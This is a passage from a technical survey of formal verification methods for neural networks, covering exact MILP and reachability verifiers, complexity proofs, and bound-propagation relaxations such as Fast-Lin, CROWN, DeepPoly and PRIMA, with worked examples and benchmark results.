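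For CIFAR-10, they checked a residual network with 107,496 units at ε = 8/255 and reached the time limit on only 0.31% of images. The network was far larger than any that a complete verifier had handled before, but it classified poorly, with a test error of 72.93% on unchanged images. Its adversarial error was between 77.29% and 77.60%. A smaller CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 had a test error of 39.14% and an adversarial error between 49.84% and 50.20%.

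Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify found the nearest counterexample 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper. MIPVerify is complete for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, as long as the input region is bounded, so that the bounds l and u exist for every neuron. α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, still uses this kind of encoding for smaller networks.

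Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, asked whether every unstable neuron needs a binary variable. In the small example, finding the smallest value of y requires only the constraints r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, because minimising y pushes each r down to its true value. Finding the largest value of y does need binary variables, because without them r could rise above its true value. Which case applies to a neuron depends on the sign of the weight after it.

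Xu and colleagues use this to halve the number of binary variables in the last layer. They also prove that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their verifier gets tighter bounds by treating each layer in turn as the last one. They report that it takes up to 58.3% less time than MIPVerify and up to 34.4% less than "standard MILP". They present the standard encoding in the looser symmetric form, so the second saving may partly reflect a weak baseline.

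### Carrying exact sets through the layers

A reachability method is exact if it computes precisely the values each layer can produce. If the input region is a polytope, a linear layer turns it into another polytope. A ReLU cuts the polytope in two where z = 0, keeps the part with z ≥ 0 and flattens the other part onto z = 0.

In the small example, the first layer turns the square into a diamond, |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The first ReLU flattens the left half of the diamond onto the vertical axis, and the second flattens everything below the horizontal axis onto that axis. The result is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The last layer adds the two coordinates, so y takes exactly the values from 0 to 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

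Polytopes can be expensive to store and transform. A list of corners quickly becomes too long, since a box with n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. A list of faces avoids this, but it is hard to update when a layer maps many dimensions to fewer. In 2019, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues applied star sets to neural networks to avoid these costs. A star set describes the points of a polytope as

c + V·α, for all α with P·α ≤ q.

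A linear layer with weights W and constant b changes c to W·c + b and V to W·V, and leaves the constraints on α unchanged. A ReLU split adds one linear constraint to each part and sets one row of c and V to zero in the inactive part. In the example, α can be the input (x1, x2). The active part for the first neuron then gains the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0, and the inactive part gains α1 + α2 ≤ 0. If a final star set extends outside the acceptable outputs, a linear program finds an α that produces an unacceptable output, and that α gives the counterexample directly.

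Both versions are complete for ReLU networks if the input region is a polytope and they keep every piece exactly. The number of pieces can double at each unstable neuron. Replacing several pieces with one larger set saves time but makes the method incomplete.

### Searching a finite set of points

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the region around an image to a finite set of points. Their tool, DLV, starts from the image and applies small steps, called manipulations, that each change some of the values in a layer. It checks the class of every point it reaches and stops when the next step would leave the region. It then moves to the next layer, where it uses the SMT solver Z3 to choose finer steps. To keep the search manageable, it changes only the values furthest from the layer's average.

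The search covers the whole region only if the steps are minimal. A step is minimal if dividing it into finer steps would not reveal a change of class that is missed by checking only its two end points. For example, steps of 0.3 from (0, 0) in the small example never go beyond 0.9 in either coordinate. The largest y at these points is 1.8, so the search reports no violation of y ≤ 1.9, even though (1, 0) violates it.

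The smallest step in a digital image is one unit of colour value, but Huang and colleagues call an exhaustive search in unit steps impractical. DLV allows some imprecision when it matches the steps in one layer to those in the next, because exact matching makes the steps too small.

Later papers disagree about what DLV guarantees. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, and notes that it scales to VGG16, a large image classifier. Tjeng and colleagues list it as incomplete, and Katz and colleagues object that its proofs hold only if the finite set represents the continuous region. This objection is about soundness as well as completeness, because DLV can report that an unsafe network is safe if the steps are not minimal.

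### Binarised networks and Boolean logic

In a binarised network, almost all weights are −1 or +1 and each neuron outputs −1 or +1, which saves memory and computation on small devices. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translate such a network exactly into a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula, can then search for a counterexample.

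One of their examples is a neuron with two inputs that applies a linear function, rescales the result and takes its sign. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when x1 − x2 is at least about −1.27. Each input is −1 or +1, so the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2. The neuron therefore outputs −1 only when x1 = −1 and x2 = +1, which makes it equivalent to "x1 or not x2". A neuron with more inputs works the same way, in that its output depends on whether enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights.

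The method of Narodytska and colleagues is complete for binarised networks whose inputs take finitely many values, such as whole-number pixel values. On a network of five fully connected layers, they found a counterexample or proved that none exists for up to 95% of the images they tried from MNIST and variants of it. The method can also check whether two binarised networks always give the same answer. It doesn't apply to ordinary networks, and a proof about a binarised copy of one would not carry over to the original.

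### Why every complete method can be slow

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the inputs and outputs. This gives a theoretical reason why the running time of all these methods can grow exponentially. NP-complete means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

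The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

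which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up the clauses. For m clauses, the output can reach m exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, while a network also accepts values in between. Take the contradictory clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A". With A = ½, the terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so the network counts both clauses as satisfied. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by having the network compute

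ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for each input and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this excludes nothing, because every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. They replaced the expression with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz's team had also repaired this part in a later version of their paper.

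The other half of the proof, that counterexamples are quick to check, had a gap too. A counterexample could consist of numbers with so many digits that writing them down takes too long. Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by guessing which ReLUs are active instead of guessing the input. This leaves a linear program, and if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one short enough to write down quickly. The original claim was therefore correct despite the gaps in its proof.

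They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for much simpler networks, with only one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, their network adds up |x − ½| over all inputs, using two ReLUs for each, and subtracts a penalty for every unsatisfied clause. The output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. The problem is also NP-hard if the weights and constants can take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

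Sälzer and Lange note that verification takes polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLUs, since a verifier can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. This guarantee has little practical value for realistic networks. The small convolutional network trained with a linear-programming bound had 121 unstable neurons on average, which allows more than 10³⁶ combinations. Yet MIPVerify explored fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image on average, because the bounds had left little to search.

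A network isn't necessarily hard to verify just because the problem is hard in the worst case, or because the network is large. The slowest network in Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST table had only 500 ReLUs, and MIPVerify left about 16% of the test images undecided for that network. Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every network, though incomplete methods can.

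## Bounds instead of exact answers, 2017 to 2019

Exact verifiers could handle the collision-avoidance networks but not most image classifiers. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, called Reluplex infeasible even for a small MNIST classifier. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, thought exact solvers were prohibitively difficult to scale even to medium-sized networks. MIPVerify scaled further, but mainly on networks with few unstable neurons.

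A proof often doesn't need the exact answer, because any valid bound that satisfies the property is enough. Several groups therefore gave up completeness and looked for bounds that are quick to compute, accepting that the result would sometimes be "unknown".

For local robustness, these methods often report a certified radius, a distance from the input within which they have proved that no counterexample exists. The nearest counterexample may be further away than that but never closer. Bastani and colleagues' measurements, by contrast, could overestimate the distance to the nearest counterexample.

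Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method will certify a radius that underestimates the true distance on some networks by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Their proof applies to distances that add up the changes to all coordinates. Like the NP-completeness result, it concerns only the worst case.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which MIPVerify used as a first step. Suppose a neuron computes z = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. Write wⱼ⁺ for max(wⱼ, 0) and wⱼ⁻ for min(wⱼ, 0). Then z lies between

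l = b + Σ (wⱼ⁺·lⱼ + wⱼ⁻·uⱼ) and

u = b + Σ (wⱼ⁺·uⱼ + wⱼ⁻·lⱼ).

A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Repeating these two steps for every layer bounds the output and takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

In the small example, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so the ReLU outputs r1 and r2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same inputs, so it adds their maxima even though r1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and r2 only at (1, −1). In a deep network, this happens again at every layer.

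### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs. A ReLU is convex, so between l and u its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). That line has slope u/(u − l), which gives three linear constraints for an unstable neuron:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

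In the small example, this gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the bound that a MILP solver starts from. It is tighter than the bound of 4 from interval arithmetic because the x2 terms cancel in the sum of the upper lines z1/2 + 1 and z2/2 + 1. It is still too loose to determine whether y ≤ 2.5 always holds. At the input (1, 0), the triangles allow r1 and r2 to be 1.5 each, although both are really 1.

In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers used these triangles in a complete verifier. He added a linear approximation of the whole network to the exact problem and used a SAT solver to choose which neurons are active. His tool was faster than earlier ones but still timed out on difficult MNIST properties. Wong and Kolter used the same triangles without splitting, which made their method incomplete but avoided the exponential number of cases.

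When a triangle bounds each unstable neuron, finding the largest possible output is a linear program. But the program has a variable for every neuron, and a verifier has to solve it for every image and every wrong class. Computing l and u for the hidden neurons in the same way means solving many more. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical for deep networks, so they and others looked for bounds that need no solver. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, gives avoiding SMT and MILP solvers as a main reason for using linear approximations.

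### Substituting lines backwards

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l)·z ≤ r ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l)

Fast-Lin then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. This produces a linear function of the previous layer, and Fast-Lin repeats the step until only the network's inputs are left.

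The result is a linear function a·x + c that is never below the output. Its largest value over a box of radius ε around x₀ is

a·x₀ + c + ε·Σ|aᵢ|.

In the small example, both output weights are positive, so the upper lines give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as the linear program. The lower lines give y ≥ (z1 + z2)/2 = x1 ≥ −1, but the true minimum is 0.

The lines for each neuron depend on its bounds l and u, so the method has to work through the layers in order, starting with the first. In each layer, it bounds every neuron by substituting back to the input, then uses those bounds to draw the lines. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, the total running time is proportional to m²n³, so doubling the width makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

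Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use the same kind of substitution in their tool DeepPoly. They illustrate it on a network that begins with the same two neurons as the small example. A second hidden layer computes

s = ReLU(r1 + r2)

t = ReLU(r1 − r2)

and the two outputs are s + t + 1 and t. The property to prove is that the first output is always larger than the second. Bounding the outputs separately shows only that the first is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, which doesn't settle the question. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference between the outputs as an extra neuron and substitutes backwards from there. The two t terms cancel, leaving s + 1, which is at least 1, so the property holds.

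### Choosing the lower slope

The lower line doesn't have to be parallel to the upper one. Any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so every such α gives a valid bound. With the same α for both neurons in the small example,

y ≥ α·(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

Setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Setting α = 1 gives only y ≥ −2, and Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives y ≥ −1. The upper bound on y is 3 for every α because it uses only the upper lines. In general, α also affects upper bounds, because they use the lower lines where weights are negative.

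Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which extends Fast-Lin by letting the slope vary from neuron to neuron. CROWN and DeepPoly both choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. That area is

(u − l)/2 · (u − α·(u + l)).

The formula is linear in α, so the area is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. If l = −1 and u = 3, for example, the area is 6 with α = 0, 3 with Fast-Lin's slope of ¾, and 2 with α = 1. The rule therefore sets α to 1 when the interval extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 when it extends further below.

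In the small example, u = −l, so every slope gives the same area. CROWN breaks the tie by choosing α = 1, which gives y ≥ −2, while DeepPoly chooses α = 0, which gives y ≥ 0. Area is a poor guide here because it depends only on the neuron, and the best slope also depends on the property. Later verifiers treat α as a variable and optimise it during the search.

Singh and colleagues keep only one lower line per neuron to avoid exponential growth in the number of possible bounds. Keeping both lower constraints, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, would remove the need to choose between them, but it would give each neuron two possible substitutions, so a sum of p neurons with positive weights would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds.

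CROWN also works for smooth activation functions, because it needs only a line above the curve and a line below it. For positive inputs, the logistic curve bends downwards, so any tangent lies above it and the line joining its end points over the input range lies below it. For negative inputs, the reverse is true. If the input can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve on the positive side, while the lower line passes through the right end point and touches the curve on the negative side. Pulina and Tacchella had needed many boxes to enclose the same curve. Zhang and colleagues report that the calculation was only about 20% slower with smooth activations than with ReLUs.

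### The same bound from duality

Wong and Kolter derived the same lines as Fast-Lin using linear programming duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program for which any feasible solution gives a bound on the optimal value of the first. A verifier can therefore use one feasible solution for a proof without solving the dual. Wong and Kolter showed how to construct such a solution in a single backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients during training.

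Suppose the aim is to find a lower bound on c·f(x), where f(x) is the network's output. The pass starts with the value −c at the output. At a linear layer, it multiplies the current values by the transposed weight matrix. At a ReLU, it changes each value v as follows:

| Neuron | New value |
|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 |
| Active | v |
| Unstable, v positive | v·u/(u − l) |
| Unstable, v negative | α·v, for any α between 0 and 1 |

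If the layers have no constants, the bound is

−x₀·g − ε·Σ|gᵢ| + Σ l·max(v, 0),

where g contains the values that arrive at the inputs, and the last sum covers the unstable neurons with their new values v.

To find an upper bound on y in the small example, the method computes a lower bound on −y, so c = −1 and the pass starts with 1. Both hidden neurons receive 1 and reduce it to ½. The inputs then receive ½ + ½ = 1 and ½ − ½ = 0. With x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, the lower bound on −y is −1 + 2·(−2·½) = −3, so y is at most 3, as before.

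The free α in this pass is the slope of the lower line. Choosing the best α for every neuron would give the exact answer to the linear program for the same l and u. Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l), which makes the pass linear and gives the same lines as Fast-Lin. The pass required little enough computation for them to include it in training, and they report an MNIST network with a provable error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

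### Abstract interpretation and zonotopes

Researchers in programming languages started from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s to analyse ordinary software. An analyser based on this theory replaces the set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. For each operation f in the program, it needs a matching operation f# on shapes that satisfies

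f(S) ⊆ f#(S) for every shape S.

If every operation meets this condition, the final shape contains every possible output, so proving that the final shape satisfies a property also proves that the program does.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied this theory to neural networks. The tool it introduced, also called AI2, works with several kinds of shape. Boxes give ordinary interval arithmetic. General polyhedra are much more precise, but with them AI2 took several days even on the smallest networks tested. Zonotopes, a compromise between the two, describe each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of error terms, each of which can vary independently between −1 and 1. Because values can share error terms, a zonotope keeps some of the relationships between them that a box loses.

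In the small example, the inputs can serve as the error terms e1 and e2, so the first layer gives z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. This zonotope is exactly the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, and the smallest box around it has twice the area.

A linear layer always turns a zonotope into another zonotope, but a ReLU may not. AI2 splits the zonotope at z = 0, sets z to zero in the negative part, and encloses both parts in a new zonotope. The split and the merge can each add points that the network never produces. To reduce this loss of precision, AI2 can keep up to a fixed number of zonotopes before merging any.

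Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the split with a formula designed for neural networks. Their tool, DeepZ, adds one new error term e for each unstable ReLU:

r = λ·z + μ + μ·e, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l))

As e goes from −1 to 1, r moves from Fast-Lin's lower line to its upper line. In the small example, r1 = z1/2 + ½ + e3/2 and r2 = z2/2 + ½ + e4/2, so y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2. Therefore y ranges from −1 to 3, as in Fast-Lin.

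DeepPoly is also an abstract interpreter, but it uses polyhedra with one upper constraint, one lower constraint and an interval for each neuron. With a lower slope of 0 or 1, the two lines enclose a triangle, which a zonotope cannot represent because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

### Nearly the same lines from different fields

The small example shows how similar the results were:

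| Method | Approach | Lower slope for an unstable ReLU | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Separate range for each neuron | – | 0 to 4 |
| Triangle relaxation | Linear program | Both 0 and 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Wong and Kolter | Dual of the linear program | u/(u − l) | −1 to 3 |
| Fast-Lin | Backward substitution | u/(u − l) | −1 to 3 |
| DeepZ | Zonotopes | u/(u − l) | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN | Backward substitution | 0 or 1, by area | −2 to 3 |
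| DeepPoly | Restricted polyhedra | 0 or 1, by area | 0 to 3 |
| True range | – | – | 0 to 2 |

Wong and Kolter came from robust optimisation, the groups behind Fast-Lin and CROWN published in machine learning, and Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly at a programming languages conference. Weng and colleagues discuss Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and Singh and colleagues compare DeepPoly with Fast-Lin, but the derivations have little in common, and the overlap between the methods was not obvious at first. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin and DeepZ are equally precise on feed-forward ReLU networks despite using very different techniques.

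CROWN and DeepPoly, published about two months apart, use the same rule for choosing the lower slope. Neither improves the upper bound of 3 in the example, because every method in the table except interval arithmetic uses the same upper line. Researchers later proved a limit shared by methods that relax one neuron at a time.

### Results on image classifiers

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, including a convolutional network with 53,000 neurons. They chose a number δ and allowed every pixel brighter than 1 − δ to become brighter, up to the maximum of 1, instead of using the usual local robustness property with a distance ε. For one image of the digit 8, only 84 pixels could change at the largest δ, 0.085. These results are therefore not comparable with proofs for changes to every pixel.

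The evaluation covered ten images at six values of δ, or 60 properties per network. On the convolutional networks, AI2 took at most 1.5 minutes for each MNIST property and at most an hour for each CIFAR-10 property. On MNIST, it proved 80% of the properties at δ = 0.025 and at δ = 0.045 with zonotopes, but none at either value with boxes.

The comparison between AI2 and Reluplex used fully connected MNIST networks and a limit of one hour per property. Reluplex was efficient on networks of up to about 600 neurons. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, it proved 3 of the 60 properties, while AI2 proved 57 using up to 64 zonotopes at a time. On a network with nine such layers, Reluplex proved none and AI2 proved 45, of which 43 needed only a single zonotope. Reluplex also found counterexamples to some of the properties on the largest network, whereas AI2 could only fail to prove them.

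Weng and colleagues measured how much precision Fast-Lin loses. On small networks, its certified radius was one-third to one-half of the exact distance that Reluplex found, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, its radius was usually within about 10% of the radius from linear programming and always within 35%, and Fast-Lin ran 33 to 14,000 times faster.

CROWN improved these radii at less than twice the running time in most of the tests, and somewhat more in others. For changes of up to ε in every pixel, Zhang and colleagues report these averages over 100 images, on a single processor core:

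| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Fast-Lin time (s) | CROWN time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.53 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 8.98 | 16.66 |

The radii are small. Pixel values usually span a range of 1, which makes one step on the scale from 0 to 255 about 0.0039. CROWN's average radius for CIFAR-10 is less than half a step, so a proof at that radius covers no other image that an ordinary image file can store. Each proof also rules out only one randomly chosen wrong class. Ruling out all nine could require an even smaller radius.

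Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network misclassified. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, DeepPoly proved 69% of the images robust at ε = 0.01, and DeepZ proved 46%. On another with 4,106 units, DeepPoly proved 79% and DeepZ 58%. DeepPoly was also up to four times faster on these networks. Its tighter bounds left fewer neurons unstable, so it had fewer ReLUs to approximate in later layers.

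The difference was largest for smooth activations. On a network with 3,010 hyperbolic tangent units, DeepPoly proved 94% of the images robust at ε = 0.015 and DeepZ proved 1%. DeepPoly took at most 15 seconds per image on average. The network is far larger than the 20 to 300 nodes that *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* gave in 2022 as the limit for recent methods, so that limit apparently excludes incomplete methods like DeepPoly.

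The largest networks were convolutional, and all of them had gone through DiffAI, a training method that makes networks easier to prove robust:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Proven by DeepZ | Proven by DeepPoly | DeepZ time (s) | DeepPoly time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
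| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

Here DeepPoly was three to ten times slower than DeepZ, whose zonotopes make better use of the many zero weights in convolutional layers. Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly is always more precise than the other tools on their benchmarks, but the second row is an exception. That difference is only about one image, but DeepZ also proved slightly more on a smaller MNIST network for ε up to 0.1, which suggests that choosing slopes by area doesn't always give the best bound. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* later presented GPUPoly, which runs on graphics processors and is as precise as DeepPoly but faster on most networks.

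When these tools failed to prove an image robust, their bounds alone didn't show whether it had a counterexample. DeepPoly left 57% of the MNIST images unproven at ε = 0.3.

Smaller input regions give tighter bounds, and Singh and colleagues used this to prove robustness to rotation. They took an image of the digit 3, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001, and then allowed any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images contained too many images that no rotation produces, and the proof failed. They then divided the range into 220 parts of half a degree each. They got a tight box for each part by dividing it into 300 smaller ranges, bounding the pixel values for each, and enclosing the results in one box. DeepPoly proved robustness for all 220 boxes, and the whole calculation took about eight minutes.

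## The limit of one-neuron relaxations, 2018 to 2026

In the small example, the triangle relaxation and every method that uses its upper line give y ≤ 3, although the true maximum is 2. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues proved that these methods share a limit and measured how far it is from the exact result.

### One framework for the fast methods

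Salman and colleagues write verification as an optimisation problem with a constraint r = σ(z) for every activation. A relaxation replaces this constraint with

σ_low(z) ≤ r ≤ σ_high(z), for z between l and u,

where σ_low is a convex function that never exceeds σ, and σ_high is a concave function that never falls below it. For a ReLU, the tightest possible choice is the triangle. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly each use one line below the ReLU and one above it, so they solve looser versions of the same problem. However cleverly they choose the lines, they cannot beat the linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron and the tightest l and u that such programs can provide.

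The framework also covers dual methods. Salman and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, so Wong and Kolter's approach has the same limit. They also prove that there is no improvement from taking the dual of the original problem, with the exact ReLUs still in it, as Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018.

The small example shows why. The dual drops the equations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 and uses multipliers μ1 and μ2 to penalise violations of them. For any μ1 and μ2, y is at most the maximum of

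ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) + μ1·(x1 + x2 − z1) + μ2·(x1 − x2 − z2),

where z1 and z2 now vary independently between −2 and 2. The best choice is μ1 = μ2 = ½. The terms in x1 and x2 then add up to x1, which contributes at most 1. Each neuron contributes the maximum of ReLU(z) − z/2, which is also 1, so the bound is 3 again. Replacing the ReLU with its triangle would change nothing, because a linear function on a triangle takes its maximum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU.

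The proof covers ReLUs, smooth activations such as the logistic function, and max pooling with windows that don't overlap.

### How far the limit is from the truth

Salman and colleagues solved the best relaxation exactly to find out how close the limit on these methods is to the exact answer. If it were close, the limit would matter little. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest bounds l and u, then one more for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

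The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact column comes from MIPVerify, run with a one-hour limit, and the other two columns give upper bounds on the adversarial error.

| Training | ε | Exact adversarial error | Best relaxation | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
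| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Linear-programming bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, the best relaxation proves about 9% more of the test images robust than Wong and Kolter's method. But it still fails to verify at least another 13% that MIPVerify proved robust. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, this gap is at least 27%. The gap is much smaller for networks trained to minimise Wong and Kolter's bound, so the limit matters most for networks not trained for verification.

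A second experiment, which also included convolutional networks, compared certified radii with the distances at which a PGD attack found counterexamples. On MNIST, the attack's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times the certified radii for all networks. This evidence is weaker because the experiment used only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may come from the attack missing closer counterexamples.

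### What the limit covers

The limit applies to any method that relaxes each activation separately, as a function of its own input z, over an interval from l to u. It doesn't apply to methods that split neurons into cases, which include complete verifiers and some incomplete ones, or to bounds based on Lipschitz constants. Salman and colleagues note that none of these alternatives is strictly better than the relaxations.

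One-neuron relaxations are loose for three reasons. They bound each neuron separately, without accounting for how its input relates to the inputs of other neurons in the same layer. Errors in the lower and upper bounds, l and u, accumulate from layer to layer, and each unstable neuron adds its own error. Most work on better relaxations has addressed the first problem.

### Semidefinite relaxations

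Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, had already proposed a relaxation outside this framework. It uses the fact that r = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r·(r − z) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables. The relaxation collects all such products in a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, as every real matrix of products is. In effect, this replaces each variable with a vector and the product of two variables with the dot product of their vectors. A variable's value is the dot product of its vector with a fixed unit vector.

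In the small example, the inputs become vectors X1 and X2 of length at most 1. The condition on r1 puts its vector on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to X1 + X2. This limits r1 to half of x1 + x2 plus half the length of X1 + X2. Adding the matching limit for r2 gives

y ≤ x1 + ½·(‖X1 + X2‖ + ‖X1 − X2‖) ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The second term is largest when X1 and X2 are perpendicular. The bound proves y ≤ 2.5, which the triangles could not do, but it is not exact.

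Raghunathan and colleagues report that their semidefinite relaxation gives tighter bounds than earlier relaxations, and meaningful guarantees on three networks that were not trained for it. But Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron, and that it was unclear how to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLUs.

The main difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every input and neuron. With 1,000 inputs and neurons in total, it has about 500,000 different entries. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids solving for the full matrix by using a semidefinite relaxation within bound propagation. It bounds a weighted sum of a layer's ReLUs from below by a linear function g·x + h, and derives a formula for h from the relaxation. The formula gives a valid bound for any non-negative multipliers, so a verifier can use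 it without finding the best ones.

### Relaxing several neurons together

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) presents kPoly, a verifier that jointly relaxes groups of k ReLUs in the same layer.

In the small example, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so the sum and the difference both lie between −2 and 2. This means z1 and z2 must lie in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The four cases worked out in the first section give r1 + r2 ≤ 2 everywhere on this diamond. The bound therefore also holds in the joint convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all four cases. This gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum.

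Grouping the neurons improves the bound only because of the limits on z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. If the only known limits were −2 and 2 for each neuron, the joint hull would just combine the two triangles, and the bound would still be 3. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the method as turning joint bounds on the neurons' inputs into joint bounds on their outputs.

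A group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ parts, and the hull has 2k dimensions, one for each neuron's input and one for its output. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with k. A layer of 200 unstable neurons has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed in *PRIMA* by approximating the hulls, and extended the method to any nonlinear activation. They report proving robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on networks with logistic activations and up to 34% more on networks with hyperbolic tangents. PRIMA could also verify a realistic network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

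### One neuron with all its inputs

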